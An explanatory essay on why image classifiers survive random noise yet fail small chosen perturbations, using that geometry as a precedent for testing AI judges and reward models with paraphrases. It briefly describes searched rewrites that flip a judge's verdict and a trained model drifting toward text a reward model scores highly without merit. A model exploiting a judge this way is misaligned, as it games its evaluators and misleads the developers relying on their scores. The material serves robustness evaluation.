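# The gap between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in image classifiers as a precedent for AI judges

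## Random corruption, chosen perturbation and AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that scores, classifies or ranks text from another model or from a person. Developers use judges to rank the outputs of competing models, to fill public leaderboards and to train new models, as Yagubyan notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). One ordinary check on a judge is to paraphrase the text and see whether the verdict stays the same. If it does for many paraphrases, what can we infer about the worst paraphrase someone could find by searching?

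Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "frog" or "truck" to a picture, have worked on a very similar question for more than a decade. They found that a classifier can keep most of its accuracy under heavy random noise and lose nearly all of it to a tiny change chosen to fool it. Whether AI judges share this weakness depends partly on logic, which applies to text as well as pictures, and partly on measurements, which have to be made separately for text.

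### The error set

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both corruption robustness and adversarial robustness using the error set, $E$, which contains every input on which a model gives the wrong output. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and $E$ is a region of that space. Any change to the picture moves the point, and robustness depends on how often, or how easily, a move ends inside $E$.

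For corruption robustness, the tester picks a distribution $q$ of corrupted pictures, for example test photographs with random noise on top, and computes

$$\Pr_{x \sim q}[x \notin E],$$

the probability that a draw from $q$ falls outside the error set. The tester settles on $q$ without reference to the model.

For adversarial robustness, the tester takes clean pictures from the ordinary distribution $p$, writes $d(x,E)$ for the distance from a picture $x$ to the nearest error, and computes

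$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[d(x,E) > \epsilon],$$

the probability that no error lies within distance $\epsilon$ of the picture. A single error inside that distance counts as a failure, however many correct points surround it. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, puts the contrast as two questions: does a failing input exist anywhere in the allowed region, and what proportion of the region fails?

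The allowed region is called the perturbation set, and it need not be a ball of radius $\epsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a free choice that defines what the attacker may do. For images, the set usually lets each pixel change by at most a small amount, often 8/255, which is eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Both definitions also assume that the change doesn't alter the right answer, so a picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog after noise is added.

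A gradient-based search for an adversarial example starts at or near the clean picture, computes for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the model's error, and moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction. It repeats the step many times, pulling the picture back whenever it leaves the perturbation set, until the model gives a wrong label or the steps run out. In the one-step version, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the new picture is

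$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output for picture $x$ with true label $y$ gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

Corruption robustness is much easier to measure than adversarial robustness. It is an average, so a decent sample gives a decent estimate. Adversarial robustness is a claim about every point in a region. A search that finds an error shows that the classifier is not robust on that picture, but a search that finds none may have been too weak, and Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst case. Published adversarial accuracies are therefore upper limits on the true figure. Ford and colleagues add that computing the true figure exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for each test picture, and nobody has a polynomial-time method for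 such problems.

### ImageNet-C

The standard test of corruption robustness comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects sorted into 1,000 classes. Three types are noise, four are blur, four imitate weather and light (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, for a total of 75 corruptions. Where possible, the corruption also varies within a severity, so that no two pictures get the same fog, for example.

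Every network classifies the same corrupted images, and the rules discourage training on those corruptions. For each corruption type, a network's score is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over the 15 types, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, scores 76.7.

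That improvement somewhat overstates how much more robust the newer network is. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer mistakes on clean photographs (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%), and when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much accuracy each network loses to corruption, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. A score on corrupted inputs reflects both general competence and resistance to the corruption, including when the model under test is an AI judge.

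### What one test implies about the other

Take one perturbation set $S$ and use it for both tests. For a clean picture $x$, let $A(x)$ equal 1 if the model is right under every change in $S$, and 0 otherwise. Let $C(x)$ be the probability that the model is right under a change drawn at random from $S$. If $A(x)=1$, no draw can fail, so $C(x)=1$. If $A(x)=0$, then $C(x)$ is some number between 0 and 1. Either way $A(x) \le C(x)$, and averaging over pictures gives

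$$\text{adversarial robustness on } S \;\le\; \text{corruption robustness on } S,$$

whatever distribution the random draws follow, as long as they stay inside $S$. Passing every change implies passing the random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same observation about the loss: the worst case over a range of changes is an upper bound on the expected loss under random noise in that range.

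The converse fails, and not by a little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, ran both tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the same limit of 8/255 per pixel. They drew 100 random changes for each picture. An ordinarily trained network gave the right label on 97.64% of the draws, and for about 90% of the pictures it was right at least 99 times in 100. Then they ran AutoAttack, a standard battery of searches, over the same range. The network's accuracy was zero. Each of those pictures had an error within reach that a hundred random draws had mostly or entirely missed. (Why chance so rarely lands on errors that a search reaches easily is a matter of high-dimensional geometry.)

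Adversarial training, or training on inputs changed to raise the model's current error, lifted the figure for searched perturbations to 46.34% and the figure for random ones to 99.63%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to random draws generally comes "for free" with adversarial training and that the reverse does not hold. The second claim is solid, but the first needs a caveat. Their random-draw figures count only the pictures that a network labels correctly when clean, and adversarial training cut clean accuracy from 94.85% to 83.83%. Over the whole test set, the ordinary network gets roughly 93% of the random draws right and the adversarially trained one roughly 84%. The inequality allows this because it gives a lower bound on a model's corruption robustness and does not rank two models.

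In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise also gave little protection against chosen perturbations. A classifier of handwritten digits, trained on pictures with random noise of the same size as the attack, still mislabeled 86% to 90% of the pictures that the one-step search produced. A network trained without the noise mislabeled about as many (89.4%). Training on pictures produced by the search reduced the error to 17.9%.

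All of this applies only to draws from the set that the search covered. The inequality doesn't apply to draws from another set, and adversarial training can reduce accuracy on them. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against small changes to each pixel. It did better than the ordinary network on average over the corruption benchmark, but much worse on fog and contrast. On the most severe loss of contrast, its accuracy was 55.3%, against 85.7% for the ordinary network. These results contradict no theorem, because fog and heavy contrast loss shift pixels much further than the training allowed. But someone who read "robust" as a general property of the network would have been badly misled.

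### Judges, rewrites and flips

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes a judge as a model that takes one or two pieces of text and an instruction, and returns a label from a small fixed set. Its benchmark covers the common forms, in which the judge answers yes or no (is this statement factually correct?), gives a score (how coherent is this summary, from 1 to 5?) or makes a pairwise choice (which of these two responses is better?). A reward model is an AI judge trained to output a numerical score, often so that developers can train another model to earn high scores. That training pushes the other model toward whatever text scores well, whether or not the text deserves it, so the judge can be fooled without anyone intending to fool it.

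A meaning-preserving rewrite is to an AI judge what a perturbation is to an image classifier: it changes the wording or layout of an answer but should not change the correct verdict. For example, a student model might explain why bread rises by writing "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps the gas." A paraphrase would be "The gluten in the dough traps carbon dioxide, which yeast gives off as it feeds on sugar." If a judge marks one version correct and the other incorrect, at least one verdict is wrong.

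Researchers reword different parts of what the judge reads. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes tests that paraphrase the answer, as in the bread example. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave the answer unchanged and reword the instruction, replacing "Is this statement factually correct?" with "Is the following statement accurate?" Safety judges read a record of what an AI agent did alongside a written policy, and Weng, Feng and Xie reworded the policy in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). These are different perturbation sets, and a good result on one does not establish how a judge will do on the others. They also differ in who controls the text, since someone who submits an answer for grading controls the answer but usually not the instruction or the policy.

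*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats it as a basic requirement that an evaluator give the same judgment when its instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. A judge that answers "yes" to everything would meet this requirement, so the harness also includes a control in which the rewritten answer clearly breaks the grading criteria and the verdict should change.

Two kinds of rewrite correspond to the two kinds of image test. A random rewrite is made without reference to the judge's verdict, as when a second model paraphrases each answer once. A searched rewrite is chosen because it changes the verdict. The two can have identical wording, because they differ only in how they were chosen.

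The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes after a rewrite. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of judges reading noisy text, compares each judge with its own verdict on the clean version and states that the result measures stability, not correctness. A judge that is wrong in the same way every time has a flip rate of zero, and a flip away from a wrong verdict can be a correction. ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, similarly records how often a network's label changes along a sequence of slightly altered pictures, whether or not the label was right. Every step of the one-way argument still holds if "the output is wrong" is replaced with "the verdict changes".

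Unlike an ordinary image classifier, an AI judge may return a different verdict when given the identical input again. The rate at which it does so is its jitter. Yagubyan asked two judges to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, with the two answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority verdict for that pair. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which made them hard to judge, and part of the disagreement comes from the changing order of the answers. (Yagubyan calls this quantity a flip rate, although the answers were not rewritten.) Setting the judge to its most deterministic mode reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

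A raw flip rate therefore mixes the effect of the wording with noise that would have been there anyway. Weng and colleagues subtract one from the other:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}},$$

where they estimate the second term by running the unchanged prompt three times. The correction is sensible for a steady judge and treacherous for a noisy one. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, a judge that already disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose, so the subtraction can make it look insensitive to wording. They decline to interpret results for any judge and task where self-agreement falls below 0.90. Nor does low jitter show that a judge is sound. In tests of 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two production judges that repeated themselves with a reliability above 0.95 and still favored an answer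 for its position in the prompt.

A judge is at fault for changing its verdict on a rewrite only if the rewrite preserves the original meaning. *reWordBench* (2025), a test of reward models, uses machine paraphrases and acknowledges that they are not strictly guaranteed to be equivalent to the originals. Weng and colleagues went further and had three annotators check each rewritten policy on six points, such as its scope and exceptions.

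If a judge's verdict holds under every paraphrase in a set, it will also hold under random paraphrases from that set. But a verdict that holds under random paraphrases may still change under a chosen one. Suppose the bread answer has 10,000 acceptable paraphrases and the judge gives the same verdict on 99.9% of them. A test that draws up to twenty at random will almost certainly find no change in the verdict. The other ten paraphrases still flip it, and a person or training process searching for a flip needs to find only one of them.

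## Why an image classifier can survive heavy noise and fail a tiny chosen change

Random noise can change a picture a lot and still leave the classifier's answer the same, because the change is mostly in directions that make no difference to the classifier. An adversarial search finds a direction that does matter, so a small change is enough to cause an error. For the simplest kind of classifier, we can calculate exactly how much the sizes of these two changes differ.

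### A flat boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. Its decision boundary, the set of points where the label changes, is flat. For a correctly labeled picture, the error set is everything on the far side of that boundary (a half-space).

Suppose the picture is a point in $d$ dimensions, at distance $D$ from the boundary. Add Gaussian noise, meaning an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the $d$ pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. The rest slides the picture along parallel to it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the part that matters is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there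 are. The classifier errs when that number exceeds $D$, so its error rate under noise is

$$\mu = \Pr[\sigma g > D] = \Phi(-D/\sigma),$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that $g$ falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives the formula that Ford and colleagues use:

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

($\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative when the error rate is below one half, so the distance comes out positive.)

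The length of the noise depends on the number of dimensions, $d$, although $d$ does not appear in this formula. The squared length is a sum of $d$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each, so a typical noisy picture lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the clean one. In Ford and colleagues' example, a linear model has an error rate of 1% under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean picture. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point would be 0.17 away, closer than the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, it is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the error.

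A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, alters each pixel value by about 1/255, which is one brightness step; the usual adversarial test allows eight. Yet the same classifier gets 99% of the noisy pictures right, because noise of length 5.54 typically moves a picture only about 0.1 toward the boundary or away from it. Ford and colleagues describe this using a sphere. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass very near the center.

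A very low error rate under noise also leaves the nearest error surprisingly close. At $\sigma = 0.1$, reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even under much heavier noise ($\sigma = 0.6$), the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. No practical number of random draws could confirm a rate that low.

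The same gap appears in the amount of noise needed to fool a linear classifier. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the required length of random noise exceeds the distance to the boundary by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives. The smallest perturbation that changed its label had an average length of 0.08, while random noise had to be about 12 times as long, at 0.97, to change the label 1% of the time. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, the half-space formula predicts a ratio of $\sqrt{784}/2.33$, also about 12. For two classifiers with curved boundaries, the random noise had to be 10 and 11 times as long as the smallest perturbation.

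### Trained networks and the linear prediction

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works for modern image classifiers. For each test picture, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, then ran a gradient-based search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be $2.33\sigma$ away. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training, others trained on noisy pictures, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

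Most of the results, plotted as medians over groups of 50 pictures, fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network's results were the furthest from the line, with errors at greater distances than predicted. A search may miss the nearest error, so it can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it. Ford and colleagues conclude that the closeness of adversarial examples is unsurprising, given how often these networks fail in noise.

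The formula can fit individual pictures less well. At $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". Those copies were about 31 away from the original. The formula puts the nearest poodle error 0.246 away, and a search aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away, which could not have been predicted from the poodle rate.

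*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) tests the same geometry in another way. For each of 1,000 test images, the researchers took 100 random directions and one direction found by a search, then rotated a perturbation of fixed length from each random direction toward the one found by the search. If the errors occupy a cap on the sphere around the image, accuracy should hold steady and then collapse as the perturbation crosses the edge of the cap. Accuracy followed this pattern for most images. A small share of images were so close to the decision boundary that random perturbations of the same length often fooled the classifier.

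A handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained was an exception to this pattern. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did much worse in noise. Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ at 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, which corrupts scattered pixels (here one in five), it scored 27.5% against 81.4%.

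The likely reason is that the digits in this dataset are almost pure black and white, so a network can begin by rounding every pixel to one or the other. Rounding erases small changes completely, but larger noise pushes many pixels past the threshold at once, and rounding then makes the damage worse. The half-space formula assumes that the network's output changes steadily as the picture changes, whereas the output of a network that rounds its input changes in jumps. Rounding is much less useful for photographs, which are full of intermediate shades, but the example shows that the link between the two kinds of robustness depends on the network and the dataset, and that a designer can break it by optimizing for one small set of perturbations.

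### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A related theorem requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let $E$ be any error set, let $\mu$ be the probability that a noisy copy of a picture lands in it, with $\mu < 1/2$, and let $\epsilon^*$ be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that

$$\epsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

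with equality when $E$ is a half-space.

The name comes from an old problem about fences: of all plots of land with the same area, which has the shortest perimeter? The answer is a disc. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability, and there the most economical shape is a half-space. To see how the bound follows, enlarge $E$ by adding every point within $\epsilon$ of it. By the inequality, a noisy copy lands in the enlarged set with probability at least

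$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon/\sigma\right),$$

which is exactly the figure for a half-space. When $\epsilon$ equals the median distance $\epsilon^*$, the enlarged set contains half of all noisy copies. So $\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon^*/\sigma$ cannot exceed zero, and rearranging gives the bound.

The theorem bounds the distance to an error from a typical *noisy* picture, not from the clean one, although its right-hand side is the same as in the half-space formula. A classifier could label a CIFAR-10 picture correctly everywhere within a distance of 5.71 and wrongly everywhere beyond. At $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside that radius. A typical noisy copy, 5.54 from the center, would be less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean picture would be 5.71 from its nearest error, too far for any search within the usual limits to find it.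 The linear model has the same error rate in noise, but its nearest error is only 0.23 from the clean picture.

Inferring errors near a clean picture from errors in noise therefore requires measurements as well as mathematics. Ford and colleagues measured trained networks and found that their decision boundaries were roughly flat in the relevant regions.

The theorem does apply directly to noisy pictures, and Ford and colleagues tested how close networks come to its bound. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, searched for an error near each copy and took the median distance. For all five networks they examined, this distance was already close to the maximum the theorem allows for a given error rate in noise. A network at that maximum can move errors further from noisy pictures only by making fewer errors in noise. On noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, most of the improvement from adversarial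 training came about this way.

Reducing a network's errors in noise is hard, even when the network is trained on noisy pictures. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with noise at $\sigma = 0.15$, labeled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. For another network, trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of the test pictures still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under that noise. By the half-space formula, each of those pictures has an error within a distance of about 0.31.

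### Searching in a few random directions

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) use the term semi-random noise for a middle case between random noise and an unrestricted search. It is produced by picking a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the picture's $d$ dimensions, then searching within it for the smallest change that alters the label. If $m = 1$, the search only determines how far to move along a random line. If $m = d$, the search can use every direction.

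With a flat boundary, the effect of the restriction is easy to calculate. Draw an arrow of length 1 from the picture straight toward the boundary. A search confined to the subspace can use only the part of the arrow that lies inside it. A random subspace of dimension $m$ captures, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of the arrow's squared length, so the usable part has length about $\sqrt{m/d}$. Each unit of travel within the subspace then gains only $\sqrt{m/d}$ toward the boundary, and the distance to the nearest error grows from $D$ to about

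$$D\sqrt{d/m}.$$

If $m = 0.01d$, or about 31 random directions out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture, the factor is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. In the worked example, the nearest error in those directions is about 2.3 away instead of 0.23, which is still less than half the length of the noise that the classifier survives 99% of the time. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore still has a large advantage over chance.

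For a curved boundary the result needs a condition. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature $\kappa$ of the boundary between two classes as $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply bent point. The distance keeps its $\sqrt{d/m}$ growth, within constant factors and with high probability, if

$$\kappa D \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

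where $\zeta$ is a number that approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The condition has to hold for every class whose boundary comes reasonably close to the picture.

A rough calculation shows where the $m/d$ comes from. A search in a small subspace travels about $D\sqrt{d/m}$, mostly sideways. Over a sideways distance $s$, a curved boundary departs from a flat one by about $\kappa s^2/2$, which is $\kappa D^2 d/(2m)$ for this search. That departure is small compared with $D$ only if $\kappa D$ is small compared with $m/d$. The condition is strict. For $m = 0.01d$, the radius of the sharpest bend must be at least 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary.

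Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, two small ones for digits and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each. They divided the measured distance by $D\sqrt{d/m}$, so a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10, even when the subspace had only a hundredth of the dimensions. They could not measure $\kappa$, which is very difficult in so many dimensions, so they inferred that it was small from the close fit and from two-dimensional slices, where the boundary looked almost straight except at corners where a third class joined.

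Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, repeated this kind of test by measuring how often attacks succeed. On networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they limited a gradient-based search to random subspaces of many sizes. When the limit applied to the total length of the change, the success rate depended almost entirely on the limit multiplied by $\sqrt{m/d}$, as the linear model predicts. When the limit applied to each pixel, the multiplier was $m/d$. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the pixels must therefore change each of them by 100 times as much to succeed equally often. (The two results agree, because a change 100 times as large to a hundredth of the pixels has ten times the total length.)

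The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ between random noise and a full search also depends on the classifier using many of its inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives an extreme counterexample, a linear classifier that uses a single pixel. If the only limit is on how much each pixel may change, random noise and a deliberate search are about equally effective against this classifier, however many pixels the image has. The gap also narrows if the noise is strongest in the directions the classifier relies on. The number of separate inputs behind a verdict matters for word edits too, although words cannot change by small continuous amounts as pixels can.

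Franceschi and colleagues also replaced the curvature condition with a looser one, which only requires the boundary near a picture to fit between two parallel planes. The boundary can therefore have kinks, which is useful because the boundaries of many neural networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges.

### One error set in many dimensions

On this account, both tests measure the same set of misclassified images. The noise test measures what fraction of noisy copies of an image fall in that set, and the adversarial test measures how close the set comes to the clean image. High dimension alone makes the gap between the two results large, even if the classifier's decision boundary has no unusual features.

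In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures and found the direction in which the classifier's decision boundary was nearest, then the nearest direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions in between. In an ordinarily trained network, even the change needed to reach the boundary in the fiftieth direction was hard to see. A small, isolated pocket of error or a sharp spike in the boundary, as early explanations proposed, would not be within reach in so many directions at once.

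Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was not flat everywhere and bent more sharply in the directions their search had picked out than in random ones. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule may work so well because a random subspace mostly misses the sharp bends. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which seems to conflict with Ford and colleagues' finding that an adversarially trained network departed most from the linear prediction. Perhaps the flattened region is small and heavy noise carries pictures well beyond it, but neither group tested this.

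If noise tests and adversarial tests both measure the same set of misclassified images, adding noise is an easy way to check a claimed defense. Ford and colleagues tested several published methods that had seemed to protect ImageNet classifiers until other researchers showed that the methods only hid the gradients that searches use to find adversarial changes. None of the methods improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the check can also reject a defense that works. The digit classifier that rounds its pixels would fail it, even though that classifier did resist small changes.

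None of this explains why networks make errors in noise in the first place. Some theorists have argued that high dimension makes nearby errors unavoidable for any classifier, but their theorems apply to data that fill a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube evenly, and photographs do not fill their space evenly. When data do, any division of the space into a few sizable regions leaves most points close to a border. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) reviews these results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats such theorems as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

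Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption on three image collections at several resolutions. The share of the space that each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. When they put their estimates into one of the best-known theorems, the resulting lower bound on the probability of a nearby error was negative, and therefore uninformative.

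Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found, across 192 trained networks, that higher resolution made attacks easier. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that sorted pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures fell more than fivefold as resolution rose from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400. The number of dimensions rose 39-fold, so the total length of the change still increased, but by much less than the length of random noise with a fixed strength per pixel would have. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of images or from the design of the networks.

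## How weakly the two kinds of robustness are linked across image models

If noise tests and adversarial searches both measure the same set of errors, a network that improves on one should also improve on the other. Researchers have tested this by training networks against one kind of change and testing them on the other, and by comparing hundreds of trained networks. They found a solid link for random noise, but a weak and inconsistent one for corruption in general. The training experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used networks that are small by today's standards, so their exact percentages are out of date, but the reasons their results differ are still worth knowing.

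### Ten perturbations and four attacks

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested the link in both directions. Using 10,000 ImageNet photographs each of birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, they trained several copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The copies differed only in how the training pictures were altered.

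To represent everyday image damage, they listed 17 perturbations and kept ten. They dropped JPEG compression and the rounding of pixel values because an ordinary network kept more than 97% of its accuracy under both. They also dropped near-duplicates. Training on any one of three kinds of noise protected a network against the other two, so they kept only Gaussian noise, and they kept one of four kinds of blur for the same reason. For the adversarial tests they used the one-step gradient search, its many-step version (projected gradient descent, or PGD), and a variant of each that steers the network toward the label it had scored lowest. The limit on how much each pixel could change varied at random from about 1 to 13 brightness steps.

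Laugros and colleagues measured robustness by dividing a network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means the alteration did no harm. An ordinary network averaged 0.85 over ten common perturbations and scored 0.00 under PGD, an adversarial attack. Training on all ten perturbations raised the average to 0.97 but the PGD score only to 0.01. Adversarial training with PGD raised the PGD score to 0.42 and left the average at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a larger network, ResNet-50, and called the two kinds of robustness independent.

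The unchanged average hides a lot of movement in the separate scores:

| Perturbation | Ordinary network | Network trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Color change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.87 |
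| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | **0.85** | **0.85** |

Adversarial training changed eight of the ten scores by at least 0.03, but large gains on noise and blur happened to cancel losses on contrast, brightness, color, shifts and rotations in the average. The networks trained with the other three attacks show much the same pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the cancellation depends on which corruptions are included. If Laugros and colleagues had kept all three kinds of noise and all four kinds of blur, as ImageNet-C does, the average would probably have risen, and they might have reported a positive link.

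Laugros and colleagues have stronger evidence that training on ordinary perturbations gives no protection against a search. A PGD score of 0.01 can't establish this alone, because the training might have pushed errors a little further from the clean pictures, but not far enough for the network to withstand the attack. They also used a weaker test, computing the harmful changes on a different network and then showing the altered pictures to the one under test. The ordinary network scored 0.73 against PGD in this test, which left plenty of room for improvement. The network trained on all ten perturbations also scored 0.73, and the one trained with PGD scored 0.98.

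### Conflicting results on the corruption benchmark

Ford and colleagues argued that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are linked, and their averages support this. On the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, but the effect varied widely by type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 80.2% on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, and from 59.3% to 82.8% on shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in low light. But it fell from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on contrast loss, with the largest drop at the highest severity.

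Training on mild Gaussian noise produced a similar trade-off. The benchmark average rose to 81.2%, slightly higher than with adversarial training, while average accuracy on images with reduced contrast fell to 58.9%. Ford and colleagues found that noise training also improved adversarial robustness moderately, though less than adversarial training did. This fits the half-space account in the previous section, which links a lower error rate in Gaussian noise to a greater distance to the nearest error but makes no prediction about fog.

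A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported the opposite result on ImageNet-C. They tested networks that other groups had adversarially trained and released. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% accuracy on the corrupted pictures, against 39.2% for an ordinary one. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. Leaving out the noise corruptions did not close the gap.

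Much of this loss comes from the network being less accurate in general. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean pictures correctly, against 75.2% for the ordinary network in the same test. Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues did, gives about 0.48 for the adversarially trained network and 0.52 for the ordinary one. By that measure, adversarial training made the network only slightly more sensitive to corruption. But a user who needs correct labels on corrupted pictures still loses ten percentage points of accuracy.

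Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, suspected that earlier researchers had trained against perturbations of the wrong size. Those researchers had mostly used networks trained to resist attacks of the usual size, without asking whether that size suited corruption. Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several limits on perturbation size. Accuracy on corrupted images was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at a limit of 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual limit of 8/255.

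Adversarial training with small perturbations improved corruption robustness more than training with large ones. The proposed explanation is that clean accuracy falls further as the perturbations grow. At 1/255, it fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%, and greater resistance to corruption more than made up for the loss. At 8/255, the loss cancelled the gain. So the network with the best adversarial robustness is not the one with the best corruption robustness, even when both are trained by the same method.

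Choosing the right limit on the size of the change helped much less with larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best per-pixel limit raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and a limit on the total length of the change raised it to 48.4%. The choice of limit also doesn't explain every disagreement between studies. At the usual limit, the adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested gained 4.6 points, while the one trained by Kireev and colleagues lost 0.8. Kireev and colleagues attribute this difference to a smaller network and different training settings.

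Corruption scores can also depend on how the images are stored. Ford and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet corruptions applied in memory and on the published versions, which are compressed JPEG files. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, one network trained on Gaussian noise got 57% of the pictures right in memory and 10% on the compressed copies. The two versions look almost identical to a person, and nobody had chosen the compression to fool the network.

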